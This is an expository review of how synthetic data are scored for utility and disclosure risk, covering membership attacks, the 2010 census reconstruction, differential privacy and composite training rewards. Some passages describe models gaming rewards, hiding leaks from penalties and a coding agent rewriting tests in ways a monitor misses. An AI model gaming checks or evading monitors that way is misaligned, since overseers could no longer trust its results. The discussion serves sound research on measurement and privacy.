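In *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic data could be used to train a model to predict a patient's cardiovascular risk when her blood pressure and cholesterol readings were missing. Their real data were records of 359 women aged 40 to 69 from a hospital in Bern. Each prediction was a probability distribution, which they scored with the continuous ranked probability score. Lower scores are better, and forecasts that are wrong or needlessly spread out score worse. Training on real data gave a score of 0.340, compared with 0.343 for data from the best synthesiser and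 0.395 for data from one that reproduced each variable separately and ignored all relationships between them.

### The argument against tuning to one analysis

An agency that knows which analysis a user plans could adjust the synthesiser until that analysis gives the right answer. Raab and colleagues advise against this. Agencies seldom know the final analysis in detail, and even when they do, synthetic data adjusted in this way will no longer show where the analyst's model fails.

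Suppose incomes in the original data rise with age until about 50 and then fall. An analyst plans to fit a straight line, so the agency generates synthetic incomes from a straight line plus random noise. The synthetic slope will be close to the original one, and the overlap will be high. In the original data, a plot of the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted incomes, would have shown that the line was too high for the youngest and oldest people and too low in between. The synthetic residuals have no such pattern, because the agency used a straight line to make the data. If the analyst adds a term for age squared, its coefficient will be close to zero, which will seem to confirm that the straight line was right.

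The harm is greatest where users have their final code run on the original data, as in the Scottish Longitudinal Study. The published estimates then come from the original data, and the synthetic file helps the analyst choose a model. Tuning the file to a model the analyst already has in mind makes it unsuitable for that purpose. *A simplified approach to generating synthetic data for disclosure control* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, describes overlap as appropriate for judging a final analysis and general measures as more useful to the person making the file.

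One objection to general measures is that they average over many relationships and can miss the one that a user needs. The synthetic files that Snoke and colleagues made from the 1901 Scottish census provide evidence for and against this objection. They include the plain regression file, which has negative numbers of lodgers, the file made after transforming the variables, and one made with decision trees. The table gives each file's pMSE ratio from a tree discriminator, where lower is better, and its median overlap for three regression models.

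| Measure | Trees | Transformed regression | Plain regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMSE ratio | 3.6 | 11 | 34 |
| Overlap, work status | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Overlap, disability | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Overlap, number of rooms | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.57 |

The models for work status and disability closely resemble those the two regression synthesisers used to generate the data. On these models, the file with negative numbers of lodgers scores 0.82 and 0.87. The model for number of rooms has no close counterpart in either synthesiser, and on that model both regression files do worse than the trees. Snoke and colleagues conclude that testing models similar to those used in the synthesis artificially inflates specific utility.

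The tree file, however, supports the reply. It has the best general utility of the three, and its ratio passes the "below 10" rule, but someone studying work status or disability would get poor results from it, mainly because of one variable, marital status. The scores also look worse because the file has 40,857 records, which makes standard errors small, so even a modest error in a coefficient can equal many standard errors.

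An agency therefore has good reason to run specific tests, provided it uses them to find faults and doesn't design the synthesis to pass them. When the synthetic data reproduce marital status poorly, the better repair is a more flexible model of marital status, which will also help other users. Copying the user's regression into the synthesiser would fix the score but hide any flaw in the regression.

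### Whether general utility predicts specific utility

The two kinds of measure agreed much more closely in Snoke and colleagues' other example, the 2013 Scottish Health Survey. They ran four regressions from a published report on mental health, two for men and two for women. Regression synthesis had the highest median overlap on all four, between 0.70 and 0.87. Trees came second, with 0.61 to 0.75, and sampling each variable separately came last, with 0.28 to 0.59. The pMSE ratio ranked the files in the same order when the discriminator included pairs of variables. Three of the four medians for regression synthesis were close to the 0.83 expected of a correct model.

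The 0.59 is surprisingly high for a file with no relationships between its variables. Many of the original coefficients were probably close to zero, with wide intervals. If so, the intervals for synthetic coefficients scattered around zero would overlap the original intervals fairly well.

Khan and colleagues looked for correlations across more files, making 17 synthetic versions each of a Polish survey on quality of life, a US census extract and a dataset about the copyists of a medieval Bible. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic data had no consistent correlation with their general measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its correlation with the average overlap over 20 or more regressions was above 0.8 in absolute value for all three datasets. For simple descriptive results, such as the share of men with a certain level of education, the correlation with overlap ranged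 from strong to almost none.

That is weaker evidence against general utility than it seems. Khan and colleagues calculated the divergence for one variable at a time and averaged the results, so it could not detect lost relationships between variables. A discriminator that includes pairs of variables might have done better. The overlap score covered so many regressions that it was itself partly a general measure. Khan and colleagues also tested their classifiers on the same original records they had used for the synthesis.

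In Faul and colleagues' study, the synthesiser that ignored relationships between variables came within about 2 per cent of the best result on five of six general measures, including some meant to compare joint distributions. On the sixth, a distance that adjusts for the scale of each variable, its error was more than twice the lowest. Someone using only one of the other five measures would have had no reason to reject it.

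The general measures also ranked two synthesisers in the wrong order. A Gaussian copula synthesiser, which models relationships in a simple way, did worse than the no-relationships synthesiser on five of the six measures, but its data gave better predictions (0.358 against 0.395, where lower is better). The gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and the prediction method was itself based on a Gaussian copula, which may have favoured the copula synthesiser. Ponomareva and colleagues report a similar mismatch for images made under differential privacy, which can look realistic but be poor training data for a classifier, or the reverse.

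General utility measures work well for identifying files with serious faults, if they can detect lost relationships. They are much less reliable for choosing between reasonable files when a user has a particular analysis in mind.

### Rewards that check one task

A reward that runs tests on a program, or checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, is a specific utility measure. The result is clear and relates to something people want, but the reward doesn't constrain anything else about the output. If a synthesiser had been rewarded for overlap on the work status and disability models, the census file with negative numbers of lodgers would have scored well, and training would have done little to remove them.

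Training on the check also makes it less informative. Normally, a program that passes a set of tests is likely to be correct, because people rarely write a wrong program that happens to pass. But training favours any program that passes, including one that handles only the tested inputs. Like the analyst with the straight line, a developer who looks only at the test results will find nothing wrong. The concern is smaller when the check covers everything the developer wants, as when the goal is a formal proof of a given theorem and a sound proof checker accepts the proof.

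A model may give vague answers wherever it can choose how precise to be. If a developer asks a language model for a range and rewards it whenever the true value lies inside, the model will learn to give very wide ranges. A score like the one Faul and colleagues used avoids this because it penalises unnecessary spread as well as error.

Developers can also reward many tasks, so that a model cannot do well by fitting only one. Khan and colleagues' result gives this some support, because overlap averaged over many regressions correlated with performance on a separate classification task. However, nobody had trained the synthesisers to raise the overlap, and the correlation could weaken if someone did.

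## Measuring what the output reveals

An exact copy of the original file does well on most measures of utility, so an agency also needs to measure how much a release reveals about real people. The table shows what an attacker might learn from a synthetic health survey. In this invented example, Maria, a 57-year-old woman from a small town, took part in the original survey.

| Type | What the attacker learns | Example |
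|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | Which record belongs to a known person | Only one record describes a 57-year-old woman from Maria's town, and it is hers |
| Attribute disclosure | A confidential fact about a known person | Every record for a 57-year-old woman from that town shows depression, and Maria has depression |
| Membership inference | Whether a known person was in the original data | Several records are unusually like Maria's, which suggests that she took part |

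Identity disclosure is easiest to define for swapped or partially synthetic files, where each record still belongs to a real person, unlike in a fully synthetic file. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, found no measure that properly captures identity disclosure in fully synthetic files. They asked thirteen privacy specialists to rate a list of recommendations over three rounds, and the panel agreed that it is important to measure attribute disclosure and membership inference.

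### Replicated uniques and attribute disclosure

Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2024) describe the synthpop package's measures of identity and attribute disclosure in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*. The user first chooses the *keys*, the facts an attacker might already know about someone. Their example uses a Polish survey of 5,000 people, with sex, age, region and size of town as the keys.

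To measure identity disclosure, the package calculates *replicated uniques*, the percentage of original records whose combination of keys occurs exactly once in the original data and exactly once in the synthetic data. In the Polish survey, 48 per cent of people had a unique combination in the original data, and 15 per cent had one that was also unique in the synthetic data.

For attribute disclosure, it follows what an attacker would do to find out, say, each person's score on a depression scale:

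1. Look up the person's keys in the synthetic file. The file contained the right combination for 65 per cent of people.
2. Check whether all the synthetic records with those keys have the same score. This left 34 per cent.
3. Check whether that score is the person's true one. This left 9.5 per cent, which is the attribute disclosure measure.

With the original file, an attacker could have learned the scores of 53 per cent. An attacker who has only the synthetic file can't carry out the third step, so they don't know which apparent disclosures are true. If they believed all of them, they would be correct about 28 per cent of the time.

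Some correct answers are not really disclosures, because anyone could have guessed them. The measure was 53 per cent for whether a person had worked abroad, but 89 per cent of the people in the survey had not, and "no" accounted for 95 per cent of the apparent disclosures. Similarly, 91 of the 92 people aged 19 were single, so their marital status was easy to guess. The package therefore warns users when one answer, or one pairing of a key with an answer, accounts for a large share of the disclosures, and lets them exclude it. In a US income survey, excluding people born in the United States reduced the measure for country of birth from 13.6 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

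This relies on someone's judgement about what everybody knows. Pilgram and colleagues instead recommend that the agency withhold some original records from the synthesiser, then use the synthetic file to predict the confidential fact for the people in those records and for the people whose records the synthesiser used. If the predictions are equally good for both groups, the file reveals only general patterns. If they are clearly better for the people whose records the synthesiser used, the file reveals information about individuals. The panel added that such a gap matters only if the predictions are also accurate in absolute terms.

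The choice of keys also affects the result. Many studies match on every column, assuming that the best-informed attacker is the most dangerous. Pilgram and colleagues tested this for membership inference on ten health datasets with 20 columns each, trying all 1,048,575 combinations of columns. The highest success rate levelled off as they added columns and then fell sharply when they used all 20, because a synthetic record that resembles a real one usually differs from it somewhere. An agency that tests only matches on every column will therefore underestimate the risk.

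### Why similarity tests miss leaks

Many companies that sell synthetic data use a simpler kind of test, which doesn't require keys. They train the synthesiser on half of the original records and use the other half as a benchmark. A synthetic record may be as close to the training records as a new person from the same population would be, but no closer. Ganev (2024), in *Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics, and Regulatory (Non-)Compliance*, describes the three most common versions:

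- *Identical match share* is the proportion of synthetic records that exactly match a training record. It should be no higher than for the benchmark records.
- *Distance to closest record* is how far each synthetic record is from the nearest training record. The 5th percentile of these distances should be no smaller than for the benchmark.
- *Nearest neighbour distance ratio* divides that distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record. A low ratio means that a synthetic record is much closer to one person than to anyone else, so this test is supposed to protect people with unusual records.

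Ganev used a made-up dataset of 2,000 points to show that the tests fail in both directions. A file that publishes the 1,000 benchmark records unchanged passes all three tests, even though those records are real too. So does a file of slightly altered copies of the most unusual training records, along with many copies of one harmless value. Each test reduces the whole file to one average or percentile, so many harmless records can hide a few exposed people.

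Safe files often fail the tests. Ganev drew 1,000 new files from the true distribution without using the training records, and only 274 passed all three tests. Of the 1,000, 48 per cent passed the distance test. About half would be expected to pass, because when two random samples come from the same distribution, either is equally likely to have the smaller 5th percentile.

Pilgram and colleagues' panel also advised against using similarity alone to measure privacy. If a file has only a few yes/no columns, a synthetic record can match hundreds of real people exactly and reveal nothing about any of them. Privacy risk depends on whether an attacker can connect the record to someone and learn something true about them.

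### Testing a synthesiser by attacking it

A membership inference attack is a more direct test. The tester knows whose records the synthesiser used and measures how well an attack can separate those people from others (a score of 0.5 again means guessing). The strongest attacks involve training the same kind of synthesiser hundreds of times on other data, with the target's record included in half of the runs, to learn how that record changes the output. This takes so much computing that few developers could do it routinely.

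Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, propose a test that needs less computation. The tester splits the original records into two groups and trains the synthesiser once on each. They then train a classifier to distinguish the two synthetic files and apply it to the original records. If the classifier can identify which group each record came from, the synthetic files contain traces of individual people.

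The table gives some of their results for a US census extract. PrivBayes works under differential privacy, and a larger ε means weaker protection.

| Synthesiser | Distance to closest record | ReMIA | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| synthpop | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| ARF | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

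A distance score below 0.5 is supposed to mean the file is safe, but the strongest attack did very well against PrivBayes with ε = 1,000. Across three datasets and eleven synthesisers, distance to closest record detected a risk in 3 of 33 cases and ReMIA in 24. The strongest attack detected one in 19 of the 21 cases where the researchers had the resources to run it. Low distance scores may mostly reflect poor realism, since a synthesiser whose records don't resemble real people's will seem safe even if it leaks a little.

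Scassola and colleagues work for a company that sells synthetic data, and its product was among those they tested. In their own results, ReMIA's scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with those of the strongest attack, so ReMIA is better for detecting that a synthesiser leaks than for choosing the safest one.

The strongest attack targeted the most unusual record in each dataset. The same attack found a risk in only 9 of 21 cases when aimed at a typical record. This seems to support concentrating on unusual people, but Pilgram and colleagues' panel recommended against testing only records picked in advance as vulnerable, because others may be more exposed. They would calculate the risk for every record and find the highest. Nobody can do this for a whole survey with an attack that needs 1,200 training runs for each target.

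Membership scores also need a baseline. Some studies use the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's membership claims that are correct with the share of members the attacker finds. If half the targets are members, an attacker who claims everyone is a member scores 0.67 without using the synthetic data. Pilgram and colleagues use (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀), where F is the attack's F1 score and F₀ is the score from guessing. An attack with an F1 of 0.75 then scores 0.25. The panel was unsure about a proposal to treat 0.2 as a starting point for deciding what is acceptable.

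The baseline depends on who the targets are. A common example of harm is an attacker who learns that someone has HIV because their record was in a dataset of HIV patients. But most tests take their targets from the same population as the dataset, so the attacker would already know the diagnosis. In a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues, the original data covered 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. A random target from that group has a 46 per cent chance of being in the data, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random target from all 322,835 young people in the city. Attacks on targets from the wider population can be much less precise.

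Language models can also synthesise data if a user puts real rows in the prompt and asks for more. In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave several generators between 32 and 128 real rows from each of 35 datasets, ran 13 attacks on the output and recorded the highest score. The average was 0.667 for LLaMA 3.3 70B, an older language model, compared with 0.580 to 0.627 for three neural networks trained on the same rows. These averages understate the risk for some people. Even when attackers could misidentify only 1 per cent of non-members as members, they correctly identified 5 to 18 per cent of members from the prompted models' output.

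### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau found out how much its 2010 census revealed by attacking its own publications. It had protected the census by swapping some households between places. It did not think swapping was enough to protect individual records, so it released only a tenth of them and did not identify any area with fewer than 100,000 people. It thought swapping was enough for tables, because they contain only counts. But it published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have just one resident.

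Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to reconstruct individual records from the census tables. Each count is the number of people with certain characteristics, so the tables for a block form a system of equations with whole-number unknowns. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident. One table gives this person's race, another their sex and age, and a third their ethnicity, which together describe a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team used software to find a set of records that fitted every table.

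They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When age is grouped into bands, only one set of records fits the tables in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can confirm this from the public tables alone. The reconstructed records are those in the swapped file, which the Bureau had considered too revealing to publish.

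The team then linked the records to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, attached a race and ethnicity to each name, and checked the results against people's real census answers. They linked 166 million people using commercial lists from around 2010, and were correct for 68 million of them (41 per cent). They linked 268 million using an accurate list taken from the census itself, and were correct for 78 per cent of them.

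Critics attacked both stages. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. Abowd and colleagues replied by calculating how much any two solutions could differ. They found that solutions could not differ at all for the 97 million people, and that nationwide no other solution could differ from theirs in more than 20.1 per cent of records, again with age in bands.

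According to the Bureau team, Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the attack was no better than guessing. The team's figures support this objection for the population as a whole. Guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block would have been right 46 per cent of the time with the commercial lists and 77 per cent with the accurate list. With the commercial lists, this guess did better than the reconstruction.

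The reply depends on the distinction that synthpop's warnings are meant to draw, between a guess that relies on a person's own record and one that would probably be right without it. About 97 per cent of people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, are White, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right whether or not she answered the census. A correct guess about her is therefore not evidence of a leak. Evidence has to come from people who differ from their neighbours. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing the most common answer is wrong for the Asian resident, and without that person's record the tables would show no Asian residents.

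In the blocks with only one solution, 3.4 million people differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity and had a combination of sex and age that nobody else in the block shared. The reconstruction correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 95 per cent of them. This is convincing evidence that the tables revealed individual answers, at least to an attacker with accurate addresses and ages. The critics were right that the national totals proved little, but those totals hid a serious failure for about 1 per cent of the population. Abowd and colleagues point out that other tables could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, which may seem more private than race.

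The Bureau used differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, for the 2020 census. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a Department of Commerce order that took effect that June, bans adding such noise to any of the Bureau's statistics. The Bureau must use coarser categories or, as a last resort, suppress figures. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy consultant Ted notes that swapping, the method used in 2010, is also random, so the ban seems to cover it too. According to Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census.

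### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a release, and the procedure must involve some randomness. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including Maria's record can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely as it would be without her record. The same limit applies to removing her record, because D and D′ are interchangeable.

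Suppose 12 people in Maria's town have depression, including her. Before publishing this count, the agency adds random noise to it, so that the published number follows a Laplace distribution centred on the true count. The density at a distance z from the centre is proportional to e^(−εz). The centre is 12 with Maria's record and 11 without it. Any published number is at most 1 further from one centre than from the other, so its density in the two cases differs by a factor of at most e^ε.

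This limits every membership attack. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Maria is in the data, the release can raise that to at most 52.5 per cent when ε is 0.1, and to 73 per cent when ε is 1. When ε is 10, the limit is 99.995 per cent, which is barely a limit. The values of ε add up over repeated releases from the same data, as Raab explains, so an agency has to limit their total. Calculations that use only the published result do not add to that total.

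All the other measures in this section inspect an output. A successful attack proves that a file leaks at least a certain amount, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one that would succeed. Differential privacy instead sets an upper limit on the leakage, which holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet. That limit can be far above the leakage that attacks find. With ε = 10, PrivBayes could in theory have revealed almost everything about who was in the data, yet the strongest attack scored 0.51. These numbers don't show whether the synthesiser was much safer than its guarantee or the attack was too weak.

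For this reason, Pilgram and colleagues' panel recommended testing differentially private files with the same attacks as other files, and relying on ε alone only when it is close to 0. In practice, companies and governments have used values of ε from 0.1 to more than 18.

Strong protection can also make data much less useful. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who may know everything about everyone except one person, which Raab and colleagues consider unrealistic. In Raab's earlier experiments on ten datasets, adding noise to a table of all the variables at once never gave data of adequate quality. Adding it to tables of two variables at a time, and building the synthetic file from those, gave usable data for most of the datasets with ε as low as 0.5.

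### Penalising leaks in a reward

A developer could train a synthesiser with a reward that subtracts a disclosure measure from a utility measure. The synthesiser could then raise its reward by leaking in ways the penalty doesn't cover:

- If the penalty is for replicated uniques, it can output each copied record twice, the same trick that defeats k-anonymity.
- If the penalty is for attribute disclosure, it can add one record with Maria's keys and a different diagnosis. She no longer counts as disclosed, but an attacker has narrowed her diagnosis down to two.
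- If the penalty depends on the 5th percentile of distances, it can copy real people in up to 5 per cent of its records, as long as the others are far enough from anyone.

These examples are hypothetical. Ordinary synthesisers would rarely do any of this by accident, so the measures are still useful for checking them. In training, though, hiding a leak from the penalty raises the reward just as much as removing the leak. Penalising the highest score from many attacks, as Byun and colleagues' measure would allow, leaves fewer ways to hide a leak, but it covers only the attacks included.

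Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit holds whatever the synthesiser learns to do. However, it must cover the reward as well as the synthesiser. RLSyn's discriminator, for example, uses original records in every round, so each round would need noise and would use up some of the privacy budget. Raab notes that differentially private adversarial networks must stop training when the budget runs out. Ganev points out that even publishing exact results of privacy tests can undermine the guarantee, because those results come from the original data without noise.

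Developers of other generative models face a similar choice. If a coding agent loses reward whenever a monitor catches it rewriting the tests, training favours rewrites that the monitor misses. Denying the agent permission to change the tests prevents rewrites regardless of the reward, provided the permissions have no loopholes.

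## Combining several measures into one score

A statistical agency can look at a dozen measures of a synthetic file before deciding whether to publish it, but a training algorithm needs a single number for each output. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. Every formula for combining measures sets this trade-off, even one chosen for convenience.

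### What each rule assumes

Suppose an agency scores the files from two generators on three kinds of accuracy, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Generator | Single variables | Regressions | Small groups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A has the higher arithmetic mean, although its file is nearly useless for studying small groups. In an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one measure fully offsets a loss of 0.1 on another, however low that other score already is.

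The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which puts B well ahead. The same percentage change in any score has the same effect on the result, so a change of a given size matters more when the score is low. For A, raising the small-group score by 0.01 has about the same effect as raising the single-variable score by 0.095. For B, the equivalent single-variable increase is only about 0.012. A score of 0 on any measure makes the result 0.

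If a file scores below a minimum threshold on one measure, high scores on other measures can't make up for it. If the agency requires at least 0.5 on every measure, it rejects A regardless of A's other scores. Raab's cut-offs for the pMSE ratio are thresholds of this kind. The agency still needs another rule for choosing among the files that pass.

An agency could instead maximise one measure under constraints on the others, for example by choosing the file with the best regressions among those that score at least 0.5 for small groups. Any improvement beyond 0.5 on small groups then has no effect on the choice.

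The last option is to avoid setting an exchange rate. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The agency discards the dominated candidates, and a person chooses among the rest, which are called Pareto-optimal. When the two measures are risk and utility, the Pareto-optimal candidates form the risk–utility frontier. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, but B dominates a generator that scores 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55.

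This rule discards fewer candidates as the number of measures grows. With ten unrelated measures, the chance that one candidate beats another on all of them is 1 in 1,024. Thees, Müller and Templ (2025) note in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* that with many measures, most candidates are Pareto-optimal.

### Why the stated weights do not settle the ranking

A leads in the arithmetic mean, but raising the weight on small groups from 33 to 35 per cent puts B ahead. The scale of each measure, its direction and its correlation with the others can affect a ranking as much as the weights do.

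Correlation matters in the composite score from *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis*, which is the mean of three measures:

utility = (ratio of counts for single variables + ratio of counts for pairs + confidence interval overlap)/3

Each of the three measures has a weight of one third, but two of them score tables of counts, one for single variables and one for pairs. The row and column totals of a two-variable table are the counts for each variable alone, so errors that lower one table score will usually lower the other. The accuracy of tables therefore has about two thirds of the weight. An agency whose users mostly run regressions could average the two table scores first, then average the result with the overlap score for regressions, which would raise the weight on regressions to a half.

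In a plain average, a measure that varies from 0 to 100 will dominate one that varies from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is min–max scaling, which gives the worst candidate on each measure a 0 and the best a 1. The result then depends on which candidates are compared. With only A and B, the scaled scores are 1, 1 and 0 for A and 0, 0 and 1 for B, so A has the higher mean, 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose a third generator, C, scores 0.10, 0.10 and 0.55 before scaling. Nobody would choose C, because B beats it on every measure. Yet including C raises B's mean to 0.79 and leaves A's at 0.67, so B now ranks above A.

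Thees and colleagues compare four invented synthesisers on two measures of utility and two of risk. They average each pair of measures and then look for Pareto-optimal candidates. With unscaled measures, these are synthesisers 3 and 4. With min–max scaling they are 2, 3 and 4, and with standardised measures they are 2 and 3. If the four measures are not averaged, none of the synthesisers is dominated, and rescaling cannot change that because dominance depends only on the candidates' order on each measure.

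Setting the direction of each measure is simpler, but a mistake can seriously distort the combined score. Lower is better for pMSE and higher is better for overlap, so one of them has to be reversed before they are added. For some measures, such as the pMSE ratio, the best value lies between the extremes, so the composite should use the distance from that value.

Another problem is that some measures are easier to raise in training than others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on weighted sums of four reward models. Two of these, CLIP and ICT, score how well an image matches the user's prompt, and two, HPS and HP, predict which images people prefer. With equal weights, the trained model's images beat the original model's 83 per cent of the time on HPS, but only 47 to 52 per cent of the time on the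 other three. Cutting HPS's weight from a quarter to a tenth made little difference. The trained model still won 80 per cent of the time on HPS and no more than 57 per cent of the time on any other measure.

Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe a partial remedy called Multi-GRPO. The generator produces a group of outputs for the same prompt. The algorithm standardizes each reward separately, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, before taking the weighted sum. A reward that varies between 0.48 and 0.52 then has as much influence as one that varies between 0.2 and 0.8. But if all the outputs in a group are about equally safe, tiny differences in their safety scores, which may be noise, will count as much as real differences in quality.

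### Weights from principal components

Principal component analysis derives the weights from the data. The analyst computes each measure on many synthetic files, standardises the measures, and finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary most from file to file, with the squared weights constrained to add up to 1. This weighted sum is the first principal component.

The method gives high weights to measures that rise and fall together, whether or not those measures matter. When two measures have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is unrelated to both, the weights are 0.71, 0.71 and 0. If the third measure counts impossible households, such as those made up entirely of children, those households don't affect the composite score.

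Dankar and Ibrahim (2022), in *A new PCA-based utility measure for synthetic data evaluation*, combined four general utility measures in this way because studies using different measures had produced conflicting results about which synthesiser was best. One measure was pMSE, and the others compare the distributions of single variables, the correlations between pairs of variables, and the mix of original and synthetic records within clusters of similar records. In the test data, the correlation measure ranged from 0.06 to 85.84, while the measure for single variables can't exceed 1. If the measures weren't standardised, the correlation measure would account for nearly all the variance and so get nearly all the weight.

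Dankar, in *On the Evaluation of Synthetic Data utility*, set the composite's weights using ten datasets and tested it on nine others with four synthesisers. The composite's correlation with the accuracy of prediction models trained on the synthetic data was 0.525, compared with 0.006 for pMSE alone. The gap was much smaller for the two synthesisers from the synthpop package (0.67 against 0.58, and 0.71 against 0.66). Dankar did not compare the composite with a plain average of the four measures, so the improvement may come mostly from using several measures rather than from the weights. Dankar also notes that the method works best when the measures are highly correlated, but the correlations reported among three of them were only 0.26 to 0.54.

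Including disclosure risk in a principal component analysis can produce a score that is dangerous to use as a reward. Thees and colleagues calculated five utility and five risk measures for eight synthesisers, each run ten times on an Austrian income survey. The first principal component correlated at 0.86 with average utility and 0.95 with average risk. It mostly reflected how closely a synthetic file resembled the original, which increases both utility and risk, so training a generator to raise this score would also make it disclose more.

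### DISCO-TAB: four discriminators in one reward

*DISCO-TAB* uses a weighted sum as a training reward. Its generator is GPT-2, an early language model, which writes each patient's record as a series of clauses such as "Age is 57". Four discriminators give the record scores between 0 and 1:

- The token discriminator looks for errors of form, such as a malformed number.
- The sentence discriminator checks each clause for a value that doesn't suit its variable.
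- The feature discriminator checks pairs of variables that are strongly associated in the original data.
- The row discriminator judges the whole record.

The reward is the equally weighted sum of these scores, multiplied by a rarity weight that keeps the generator from neglecting uncommon diagnoses:

rarity weight = 1 + α × max(0, log(N/(N_y × K)))

N is the number of original records, N_y is the number with diagnosis y, and K is the number of possible diagnoses. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and 10 per cent of patients have the rarer one. With α = 1, the weight is 1 + log 5, or about 2.6, for the rare diagnosis and 1 for the common one. A rare record with 40 per cent of the maximum quality score then gets a slightly higher reward than a perfect common record, so the choice of α matters a great deal. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also limits how far the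 generator can exploit the weight.

The researchers averaged the sentence discriminator's score over clauses so that no single violation would dominate. Each record in their heart failure data has 13 variables, so if one value is impossible and the other three discriminators miss it, the record loses only 1/13 of its sentence score, or about 2 per cent of the total reward. A designer who thinks impossible values should disqualify a record therefore needs a threshold.

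The researchers trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. DISCO-TAB outperformed all seven competing synthesisers on six of nine datasets. On the heart failure data, which has 299 patients, it had a perfect F1 score of 1.000, and the next best was 0.877. On a diabetes dataset with 100,000 records, it scored 0.865, below the best competitor's 0.969.

The discriminators had equal weights but again differed in influence. Removing the row discriminator reduced average performance by about 9 per cent, while removing any one of the others reduced it by 1 to 4 per cent.

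No part of the reward penalises disclosure, and the results suggest that this mattered. The researchers also calculated a composite called FAITH, the plain average of four scores:

| Generator | Obeys logical rules | Preserves correlations | Not too close to a real record | No out-of-range values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MostlyAI | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| DISCO-TAB | 0.875 | 0.984 | 0.230 | 0.992 | 0.770 |
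| TabDDPM | 0.198 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.639 | 0.677 |

The 0.230 means that 77 per cent of DISCO-TAB's records were within the chosen privacy distance of a real patient's record. This is a serious warning for medical data, though closeness does not prove disclosure, and an average of 0.770 barely reflects it. The geometric mean is 0.67, and a floor of 0.5 would reject the file. The researchers call the low score a deliberate choice to put clinical usefulness first. The low score also raises a question about the perfect score on heart failure. If the generator had trained on any of the patients in the test set, near-copies of their records would have made the classifier look better than it was.

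### Pareto-guided training of an image model

Ba and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a set of Pareto-optimal targets. They argue that a single target for all prompts encourages reward hacking, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. If the best possible score for a prompt is 0.7 without exploiting flaws in the reward, and the target is 0.9, the model can only get closer by exploiting those flaws.

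Their method finds a separate set of targets for each prompt:

1. Before training, the model generates 50 images for the prompt, and the four reward models score them. The Pareto-optimal sets of scores become the targets.
2. During training, the algorithm pairs new images that fall short with these targets so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, a technique known as optimal transport. It then adjusts the model to shorten the distances.
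3. At intervals, a vision-language model inspects the images for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the researchers' system drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.
4. Once only reliable reward models are left, the targets come from the current batch. The algorithm moves each image's scores towards those of images that dominate it.

The remaining reward models, ICT and HP, had predicted people's choices correctly about 88 per cent of the time in a separate test, compared with 60 per cent for CLIP and 73 per cent for HPS.

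The table compares the method to training on HP alone and to the weighted sum that did best on all four rewards together. The first four columns give the percentage of images that scored higher than the original model's on each reward.

| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52 | 90 | 44 | 57 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum | 51 | 56 | 47 | 86 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
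| Pareto-guided | 56 | 85 | 44 | 62 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Ten people also compared pairs of images for 300 prompts. They chose the Pareto-guided model's image over the original model's in 76 per cent of comparisons, over the weighted-sum model's in 80 per cent, and over the HP-only model's in 61 per cent.

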